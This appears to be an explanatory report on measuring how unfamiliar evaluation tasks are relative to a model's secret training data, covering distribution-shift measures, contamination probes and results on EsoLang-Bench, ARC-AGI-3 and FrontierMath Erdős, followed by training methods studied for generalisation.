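An embedding represents an item as a list of numbers, chosen so that similar items are close together. An evaluator can embed the training data and a test item, then measure how far the item is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. This distance depends on the kind of similarity the embedding captures.

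Voigt and colleagues built two embeddings for small arithmetic programs. To capture structure, they parsed each program into a tree and counted its small subtrees. To capture behaviour, they ran each program on a fixed set of inputs and rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered. The programs log(exp(x)) and x are identical in behaviour but not in structure. Changing one operator in a longer program can leave most of its structure intact but produce a completely different curve.

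They could measure both distances because they had generated all the programs and knew which ones the model had trained on. The payments company has no training set to embed, and its tickets have no simple equivalent of an output curve. A general text embedding would probably group its tickets by topic, so two tickets about late refunds could be neighbours even if one requires changing a constant and the other requires a new way of locking the database.

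### Training a classifier to tell two sets apart

An evaluator can also measure the distance between two sets of tasks by how easily a classifier distinguishes them. The idea goes back to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of tasks from the two sets, labels each task with its set, trains a classifier on part of the mixture and measures its error rate e on the rest. The *proxy A-distance* is then

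d = 2(1 − 2e)

Suppose the company mixes benchmark issues with its own tickets. If the classifier does no better than chance, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it gets one task in ten wrong, the distance is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. A perfect classifier gives the maximum, 2.

The formula approximates a more general distance. Each classifier of a chosen type labels some share of each set as "company", and the distance is twice the largest gap between the two shares that any of these classifiers produces. A classifier that is wrong about 10% of each set labels 90% of the company's tickets and 10% of the benchmark issues as "company", so its gap is 0.8, and twice that is 1.6.

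This method needs samples from both sets but no correct answers. It can't directly measure distance from secret training data, though the company could use public code as a stand-in. The method can also compare the benchmark with the company's tickets, which requires no training data.

The measured distance depends on the type of classifier. A linear classifier can miss a separation that a nonlinear one finds, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates. A powerful classifier may rely on trivial differences. If every company ticket begins with "PAY-", the distance will be close to 2 even if the work is the same.

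A small distance does not guarantee good performance either. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They represented the words in three ways:

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Training loss | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
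| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it also discarded information needed for the task. Structural correspondence learning, which links words that play similar roles in both kinds of text, kept much more of that information. The distance between the two kinds of text was almost the same under both methods, but the error rate was more than twice as high with the random projection.

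### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. For a classifier h, a source S whose correct labels are known and a target T, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the source and the target. The distance d is a stricter relative of the one above, based on how often pairs of classifiers disagree in each set. The last term is

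λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve on the two sets.

With a source error of 10% and a distance of 1.6, the bound is 10% + 80% + λ, or at least 90%. The distance from a trained classifier can only underestimate d, because a better classifier might separate the sets more fully, so this figure is not a certified upper limit.

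λ is the more serious difficulty. Suppose the classifier sorts tickets into genuine bugs and user mistakes, and the company's tickets have the same wording as public ones, in the same proportions, so that d = 0. If the company applies the same rules as public projects, a single classifier may do well on both, and λ can be close to 0. But suppose the company reverses the public rule for 30% of tickets. Every classifier must then be wrong about each of those tickets in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 0.3. A classifier with a 5% error rate on public tickets could then have a 35% error rate at the company.

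The tickets are identical in the two cases, so the company cannot tell which case it is in by analysing their text. It has to look at the correct answers for some of its own tickets. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately, there would be no need to adapt a classifier from another source. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

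The theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers from a family of limited complexity, so it does not directly give a useful number for a language model that writes patches. Here it mainly shows that similar inputs are not enough to expect good performance on the test task without some reason to think that one method works on both that task and the training data.

### Similar text and similar methods

A task can look strange but need a familiar method. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 got the highest score in any esoteric language, 11.2%, when it could run its programs and revise them up to five times. The models are no longer the newest, and the comparison is confounded because the esoteric languages are awkward by design. Even when a model knows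 the right algorithm, writing it using only Brainfuck's eight commands is difficult.

In one of the repositories that Chen and colleagues disguised, the bug was that Django overwrote a display method the user had defined. The agent submitted the same patch in both versions, but took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one. Most text-based measures would put the disguised version far from the original, although the required fix was the same.

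A text-based measure can also place tasks too close together. In the letter-counting problems from Sun and colleagues, the training and test questions have nearly the same wording, but the test questions need a different method.

### Tasks that are also new to the developer

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposes testing for *developer-aware generalisation*, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise, developers can anticipate the kind of test and do much of the generalising themselves, by writing rules for it, generating thousands of practice problems or building suitable tools. Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark with this in mind.

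When training data is secret, an outside evaluator can still apply this standard by asking when a type of task became public, whether the developer had access to it and whether preparing for it would have been worth the money. The payments company can be fairly confident that no developer trained a model for its unpublished library. Sharma and Chopra make a similar argument about esoteric programming languages, which have almost no commercial use. That argument weakens once a benchmark becomes well known, because a high score then has commercial value of its own.

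Whether a task is new to the developer doesn't measure how far it lies from the training data. For example, a sum of two random 30-digit numbers is almost certainly new to everyone, but the method for adding them is familiar.

### A procedure without access to the training data

An outside evaluator can combine these methods. For the payments company, the steps would be as follows.

1. **Record dates and access.** List when each test item was written, when it became public and who could have seen it. Private tickets written after the model's release, and never sent to its developer, justify high confidence that the model did not train on those exact items. They justify none about how far the items are from its training data.

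2. **Probe for recall.** Give the model identifiers and fragments of the public items, then do the same with private tickets it cannot have seen. The private tickets show how often the model can guess such details. Verbatim recall of a patch is strong evidence of exposure, while a lack of recall is only weak evidence against it. With token probabilities and a matched reference set, a membership test can add something, provided the evaluator reports its power. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating "no contamination detected" together with the method and level of access behind it.

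3. **Disguise the familiar items.** Run the model on original and disguised versions of the older items, as Chen and colleagues did, with recent items as a control. A drop only on the older items is moderately good evidence that familiarity was raising the score. No drop leaves open that the model remembers the repair under any names.

4. **Train a classifier on benchmark issues and company tickets.** Remove templates and project names, then train it again. A large remaining distance shows that the sets differ, and the features the classifier relies on may suggest how. A small distance gives only low confidence that results will carry over, because it says nothing about λ.

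5. **Compare the methods required.** Have engineers who don't know the model's results describe the fix for a sample from each set and look for public precedents. Their judgements are subjective, and people may not find the same things unfamiliar as a model does. This gives moderate confidence at best, but it can find differences in method that the text conceals.

6. **Score a random sample of the company's own tickets.** This supplies the labelled target tasks that the other steps lack. It justifies high confidence about the source of those tickets, within the margin that the sample size allows, even if the company never learns how far they were from the training data.

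## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks, and how frontier models score on them

Measuring how far a task lies from a model's training data is hard when that data is secret, so some researchers instead build tasks the model is unlikely to have practised. They do this in four main ways, each of which needs a control because a new task may be harder than the familiar one or less new than it looks.

| How testers make the task unfamiliar | Example | Control |
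|---|---|---|
| Change a rule of a known task | Adding numbers in base nine | The same items under the usual rule, and a check that the model understood the new one |
| Use a rare or invented language | Writing programs in Brainfuck | The same problems in a common language, and an invented language that is just as convenient |
| Give no instructions | Games whose rules and goal the player has to discover | People playing for the first time, and private games that differ in kind from the public ones |
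| Use problems with no published solution | Open conjectures in mathematics | A list and a budget fixed in advance, with every failure reported |

### Changing the rules of a known task

In base nine, 7 + 5 = 13, because the sum is one nine and three ones. A model with a general method for addition only has to carry at nine instead of ten, while a model that mostly recalls familiar sums will tend to answer 12. A low score on base-nine sums could also mean that the model misread the instruction, or that base nine takes more steps. Running the same sums in base ten shows how well the model adds, and a few single-digit sums in base nine show whether it interpreted the instruction correctly.

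Researchers have often changed superficial features of a test while keeping its rules the same. Sharma and Chopra cite two such results from 2024. Reordering the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, reduced accuracy by up to 13%. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on newly written school mathematics problems than on GSM8k, the set that the new problems imitated. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures are weak evidence of current models' limits.

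Newer models still show some weakness of this kind. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its score on the repositories that Chen and colleagues disguised. Sharma and Chopra also cite a 2026 test in which frontier models had to recognise convex functions. The models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from about 1.0 for functions with two levels of nesting to about 0.2 for functions with 100.

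Neither of these tests changed a rule. The games in ARC-AGI-3, described below, do have rules unknown to the model, and the best system now plays them almost perfectly. Unfamiliar rules alone therefore do not necessarily make the newest models fail.

### Programs in esoteric languages

EsoLang-Bench, which Sharma and Chopra released in March 2026, uses five esoteric programming languages: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. A Brainfuck program moves along a tape of memory cells and changes one cell at a time. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid of instructions, and execution can move through it in several directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have an effect. Unlambda builds every program out of a few basic functions. All five languages can in principle express any algorithm that Python can.

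The 80 problems range from adding two whole numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The model receives the language's documentation and a description of the problem, but has no web access. Its program has to produce exactly the right output in six test cases. Sharma and Chopra ran GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 with five ways of prompting, three of which allowed revisions. These are the best scores that any model reached with any of the five:

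| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In the esoteric languages, the models solved problems only from the easiest quarter of the set. GPT-5.4's score of 11.2% in Befunge-98 means it solved nine of those 20 problems. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than a percentage point on average.

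These languages are awkward as well as unfamiliar. Sharma and Chopra write that both causes contribute, and in describing the design they call the exotic syntax the more important one.

The number of public repositories in a language is a poor predictor of the models' scores. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace, yet the models did best in it. But the errors suggest that unfamiliarity matters. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts failed before the program could start, even though the prompt explained the grammar. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, its programs were more likely to run and give the wrong output.

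The 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 therefore reflects both awkwardness and unfamiliarity, and the effect of unfamiliarity alone is probably smaller. Testing a model on two other languages would help separate the two effects. The first would be an invented language with all of Python's conveniences but a new vocabulary and grammar, which would make it unfamiliar without being awkward. The second would be Python restricted to operations as crude as Brainfuck's, which would be awkward but familiar.

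Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study similar to the invented-language test. It used Pyth, a terse language derived from Python, and solved examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help much more when the new language resembles a known one.

A programmer who had to write many Brainfuck programs would probably start by writing a translator from Python. The models in this test couldn't do this because they had no tools of their own and could write at most 32,000 tokens per reply, so the 11.2% score doesn't establish a limit on current systems.

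### ARC-AGI-3 and its scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, has produced three generations of ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine mechanics from earlier levels.

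*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains how the designers tried to keep the games new. They used no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go", and they avoided similarities to existing video games. They considered two of their own games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, and required that it never complete a level after the first.

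The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a November 2026 paper on the benchmark, notes that the formula divides by the square of the model's action count. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns about a quarter of the credit for a level. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

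A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model won 60% of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public ones. Individual people fail some games, and many take more actions than the median.

On the Semi-Private set, whose games ARC Prize does not publish, scores rose within six months as follows:

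| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it ran with the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. By December 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, was calling the newer GPT-6.2 Astra the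 latest frontier model.

### Testing a model or a system

The two harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses the conversation when it gets long (*compaction*).

OpenAI had measured the effect of these features in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The model itself was unchanged, so the harness accounts for the whole difference. OpenAI stands to benefit from this finding,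 but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

Astra's scores at different settings suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. Its best score in the Standard harness, at maximum effort, was 34 points below that 96.7%. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain from the adapter presumably comes from how it handles the game's history.

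The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so its scores are suitable for comparing models. The Provider Adapter measures a model together with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what someone using a commercial coding tool gets. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

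The adapter stores and condenses text and has no information about the games' rules, so it would also be wrong to credit it with solving them. The developers of a harness written for one benchmark, however, may have done some of the generalising themselves. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%, but this claim is unverified. *Schema* (2026) tested a harness for discovering a game's rules by writing programs, and concluded that frontier models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.

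ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols. ARC Prize treats results like these as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such help.

The payments company should look for results from a harness like the one it will use. If its coding tool preserves reasoning and compacts long sessions, the Provider Adapter matches it better. If its own software starts a new conversation for every request, even the Standard harness results may overstate how well the model will perform there.

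### Practice on a published format

Once a benchmark is public, a developer can practise on its format without seeing any private item. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. The developer has a model invent tasks in the same format and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. Once the model has trained on millions of these tasks, the private items will probably resemble something in its training data.

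The foundation believes that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model had received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC and no key to the colours, but it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those digits stand for in ARC tasks. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score.

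Developers can practise for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. Since March 2026, they have known what the grid and controls look like and that the first level is easy, and they have had 25 public games to imitate. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that private test items differ in kind from anything published. That would make imitation less useful, but developers would still know the format.

It is unclear how much practice contributed to Astra's score. According to *Schema*, models whose training data predates the benchmark reached at most 30% in the basic harness. Astra scored about twice that, but it is also newer and probably stronger in other ways. The experiments with memory also show that part of the earlier failure was not caused by the games being unfamiliar.

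A direct test of how much familiarity with the ARC-AGI-3 format raised the model's score would use new games that no AI developer had seen, with a different display, different controls and different designers. If first-time human players found these games as hard as ARC-AGI-3, any drop in the model's score would be a fair estimate of that effect.

A recent release date is no substitute for such a test. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and there is plenty of public writing about the original.

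### Mathematics without a published solution

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. Each problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, through a service that retained no data. None of these models solved any of the ten within 30 minutes. The contributors dropped two other candidates because a solution followed quickly from existing literature.

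The organisers then ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. (The project accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic.) Thirty specialists graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor revisions. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

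Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, went further by using problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were open in August 2026. He chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In the official test, it gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

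A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also gives results for further attempts by Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counts solutions by both humans and AI.

| Conditions | Conjectures solved, out of 68 |
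|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt each, $300 per attempt | 2 |
| Astra, all attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 |
| Anyone, by any means, up to 29 October 2026 | 17 |

On their own, two successes against none would be weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. By the rule of three, a model that fails on all 68 problems could still have a success rate of about 4% on comparable ones. But Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, which strengthens the evidence by showing that its two official successes were not lucky runs.

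The scores may still understate mathematical ability, because a model also has to translate its argument into Lean. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026 with an 18-page written proof. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Many of the 17 solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October. Later models may train on these proofs, so Epoch AI drops every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compares models on the rest.

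### Recalling a method for an unsolved problem

Solving an open problem doesn't necessarily require a new method. A model can't recall a solution that doesn't exist, but it can recall existing methods that might lead to one. In Epoch AI's test, the models could even search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

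In First Proof, three systems solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar problem. Several solutions followed the earlier paper's wording line by line and even used its labels, without citing it. But one system solved a problem about stochastic differential equations with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems structurally close to published results.

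Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 74 is elementary. The conjecture concerned whether an infinite graph that is close to being two-colourable could still need infinitely many colours. Astra's argument deletes a few edges at a time until two colours are enough, then restores the edges in stages using only one extra colour. The individual steps are familiar to specialists, but mathematicians have not yet studied the argument closely enough to say how much of its overall plan is new.

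### Reported successes and unreported failures

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many. The success rate therefore can't be calculated from the announcement. It would be 50% if there were 20 attempts in total and 0.5% if there were 2,000.

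Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao listed this problem and several others. Companies often leave out what the work cost and how much human experts helped, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof, since they prove that AI systems can sometimes solve important open problems, but they are a poor basis for predicting success on the next problem.

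Epoch AI's figures show how much selective reporting can hide. An announcement that Astra had resolved five notable conjectures, one dating from 1931, would be true but would leave out 63 unsolved conjectures and at least 178 failed attempts.

Fixing the list in advance also makes it possible to report results from outside the test as a share of a known total. By late October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, although nobody outside the groups involved knows what all of the solutions cost. The list is still biased, because Bloom chose it from problems that were open in August. He roughly estimates that AI systems had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this quality, which could not be included. The scores therefore cover only important problems that earlier attempts had not solved.

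### Recombining known methods or acquiring new ones

Researchers interpret this record in two ways. *ARC-AGI-3*, written before Astra's results, argues that models "remain bound to task-specific training", although they now learn reasoning chains for a kind of task instead of the task data. On this view, a model can automate a field if its training covered the field's knowledge and it can get exact feedback on whether its answers are right, for example from a proof checker. Human reasoning ability, according to the paper, does not depend on knowing the domain. AI systems tend to do best on First Proof problems close to the literature, which fits this account.

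Others hold that models now learn methods while they work. OpenAI published a statement with Astra's launch from Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who says the model made a step change in solving novel environments and in "how efficiently it learns to do so". ARC Prize's analysis describes how Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning moves. In April, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor reported Chollet's view that rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards general intelligence. He made that judgement before anyone knew the result, which gives it more weight than an interpretation made afterwards.

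Quanta Magazine describes a similar case in mathematics. An AI solved a problem using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems.

Most of the evidence fits both accounts. The games in ARC-AGI-3 use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so a model could win by recombining ideas it already had. But it would still have to discover which ideas applied to a game it had never seen, and one can reasonably call that learning. The case in *Quanta* also fits both accounts, because the AI system used an existing branch of mathematics but found a new way to attack a particular problem. Part of the dispute is therefore about how broadly to define a "method".

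The accounts make different predictions about tasks whose method is absent from the training data, such as a company's ticket that needs a technique with no public precedent. A clear test would need a capable model whose whole training set is open. Researchers would remove every example of some method, train the model, and then give it tasks that require the method, with feedback but no worked solutions. If the model developed the method and then used it to solve different-looking tasks in fewer attempts, it would have acquired something new. If it kept failing until someone trained it on examples, that would support the recombination account. Sun and colleagues ran similar experiments, but they controlled only the last stage of a small model's training.

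A weaker test is possible for commercial models whose training data is secret. Independent designers could build another set of games in an unfamiliar format and run the best existing systems on it the day it is released, with the same general-purpose memory features as in the Provider Adapter. A score close to Astra's 99.9% would be strong evidence that practice on the ARC format was not responsible for that result. If the score was low and rose only after developers trained new models on similar games, that would suggest practice was responsible for Astra's result.

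## Training and inference methods that improve results on unfamiliar tasks

Developers can try to improve a model's results on unfamiliar tasks by changing its training data, training it further through trial and error, or giving it more computation when it attempts the task. With a commercial model, it is hard to tell whether a method improved results on distant tasks or brought those tasks into the training distribution. The clearest evidence therefore comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch on data they had generated themselves, though frontier models may respond differently.

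### More varied training data

Voigt and colleagues controlled how far test programs were from training programs using their two distances between arithmetic programs, one for structure and one for behaviour. They listed about 7 million programs with up to six operators. For each test, a model saw 1,000 input–output pairs from a hidden program and had to write a program that gave the same outputs. The *pass@1* score is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt.

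They drew training sets of a million programs in three ways. The syntactic set covered program structures as evenly as possible, and the semantic set did the same for behaviours. The diverse set sampled evenly from groups of programs that compute the same function, so it varied in both respects. Each had a matching test set of 1,000 held-out programs. The pass@1 scores were:

| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
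|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Voigt and colleagues report that diverse sampling raised performance on unfamiliar distributions from about 10% to about 19%. The 10% is the semantic model's score outside its own test set; the gain over the syntactic model's equivalent score is only 4 to 6 points. On the semantic test, specialised training beat diverse training by nearly 12 points, so a developer who knows exactly what users will ask for might do better to specialise.

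In these tests, only the frequencies of different programs changed. To test programs further from the training data, the team trained models on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of one space and tested them on the outer 20%. Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference, with 13.1% solved both inside and outside the training region. Unfamiliar structure reduced the score from 18.8% to 13.0%. Larger models did better overall but did not close this gap. The outer programs may also be harder, and the team did not train a model on them to check. The team measured the benefit of diverse sampling only for changes in frequency, not for structures absent from training.

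Varied data can also change the kind of solution a model learns. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt shows one example of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new triple. The right answer is "sky" after "cat sun sun, dog sky" and "dog" after "cat sun cat, dog sky".

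If each token always plays the same role in training, the model can use a shortcut. Suppose "cat" and "dog" appear only as A, the first token in a pattern, and "sun" and "sky" only as B, the second. The model could learn that "sun" in third place means "repeat the latest token", without comparing tokens. Li and Webb checked for such shortcuts by reversing the roles. After "sun cat sun, sky dog", the correct answer is "sky", because the third token repeats the first, but the shortcut gives "dog".

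With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each used in only one role during training, the models did well on ordinary test items but failed the reversed ones. With a larger vocabulary they passed both, even when each token had only one role in training. This may be because learning a separate role for each of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them.

Li and Webb also tested whether the models represent the rule separately from the tokens. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations on ABA and ABB examples, added it to the activations for a new prompt, and measured how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. A high switching rate, or *flip rate*, indicates that the model does represent the rule separately. When tokens could fill either role, the flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With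 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%.

The researchers took these measurements when each model first reached 95% accuracy, so the models had learned different solutions despite their similar scores. With much longer training, even the models with small vocabularies came to represent the rule. In this study, the tasks furthest from training on which variety helped used familiar tokens in reversed roles, under rules the model had already practised.

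### New combinations of known parts

Researchers test composition by training a model on every part of a task but holding out some combinations of the parts. *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) uses coloured grids like those in ARC-AGI for this test. Each grid contains an object with one of two shapes and one of two colours, and the network must apply one of two actions to it, which makes eight combinations.

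The networks trained on four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and action: a base combination and the three that differ from it in one feature. Every shape, colour and action therefore occurs in training. Of the four held-out combinations, three differ from the base in two features and are one step from the nearest training combination. The fourth differs in all three features and is two steps away.

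When the actions moved the object, a transformer drew about 40% of the images correctly at one step, and two other standard networks drew at most 10% correctly. At two steps, none of the three drew any image correctly. The errors help to explain how a network can learn every part but fail on the combination. At one step, one of the networks usually drew the right object but moved it in the direction paired with that object in training. It had apparently learned the object and its movement as a unit, which fits the four training combinations as well as learning them separately.

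Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also designed a network that copies pixels in whole rows and columns. It scored 100% at two steps when the actions moved the object, which suited its design, but failed when they rotated it. All these networks were tiny and trained on only four combinations, so their failures are weak evidence about how a large model trained on many thousands would perform.

Changes in training can help models combine what they already know in new ways. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) reports that a small transformer trained with meta-learning learned to combine known transformations, such as moving and rotating an object, in ways it had not seen. In this training, the rules change from one exercise to the next, and the model has to infer them from a few examples. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis object that models trained this way may have learned only the range of tasks that the exercise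 generator can produce, in which case the benefit may not extend beyond that range.

The order of training also matters. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), a two-layer transformer could handle five rules and a four-layer transformer ten when the rules were introduced one at a time. Both could handle fewer when trained on all the rules at once. Learning more rules is still a smaller achievement than handling a rule that never appeared in training.

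### Longer problems than those in training

To test length generalisation, researchers hold out every problem above a certain length. Even a model with a general method should do somewhat worse on longer problems. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve about 90% of ten-step problems, 82% of twenty-step problems and 61% of fifty-step problems. A steeper fall suggests that the method itself breaks down. Voigt and colleagues cite theoretical work on one cause, which is that a transformer may learn a shortcut tied to positions in the text if that is simpler for it to represent than a procedure that works at any length.

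In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations, trained a 100-million-parameter model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and tested it on problems with up to 20. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct. Given 128 attempts per problem, the model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20.

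The team then tried *mid-training*, a further stage of ordinary training on worked solutions, here to problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Problems in the original training had at most 10 operations, and those in the later stages had at most 14.

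### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new capabilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

To distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of existing ones, researchers compare pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. With 128 attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points but pass@128 by only about 8. Critics of the stronger claims for reinforcement learning cite results like this, in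 which the trained model's advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

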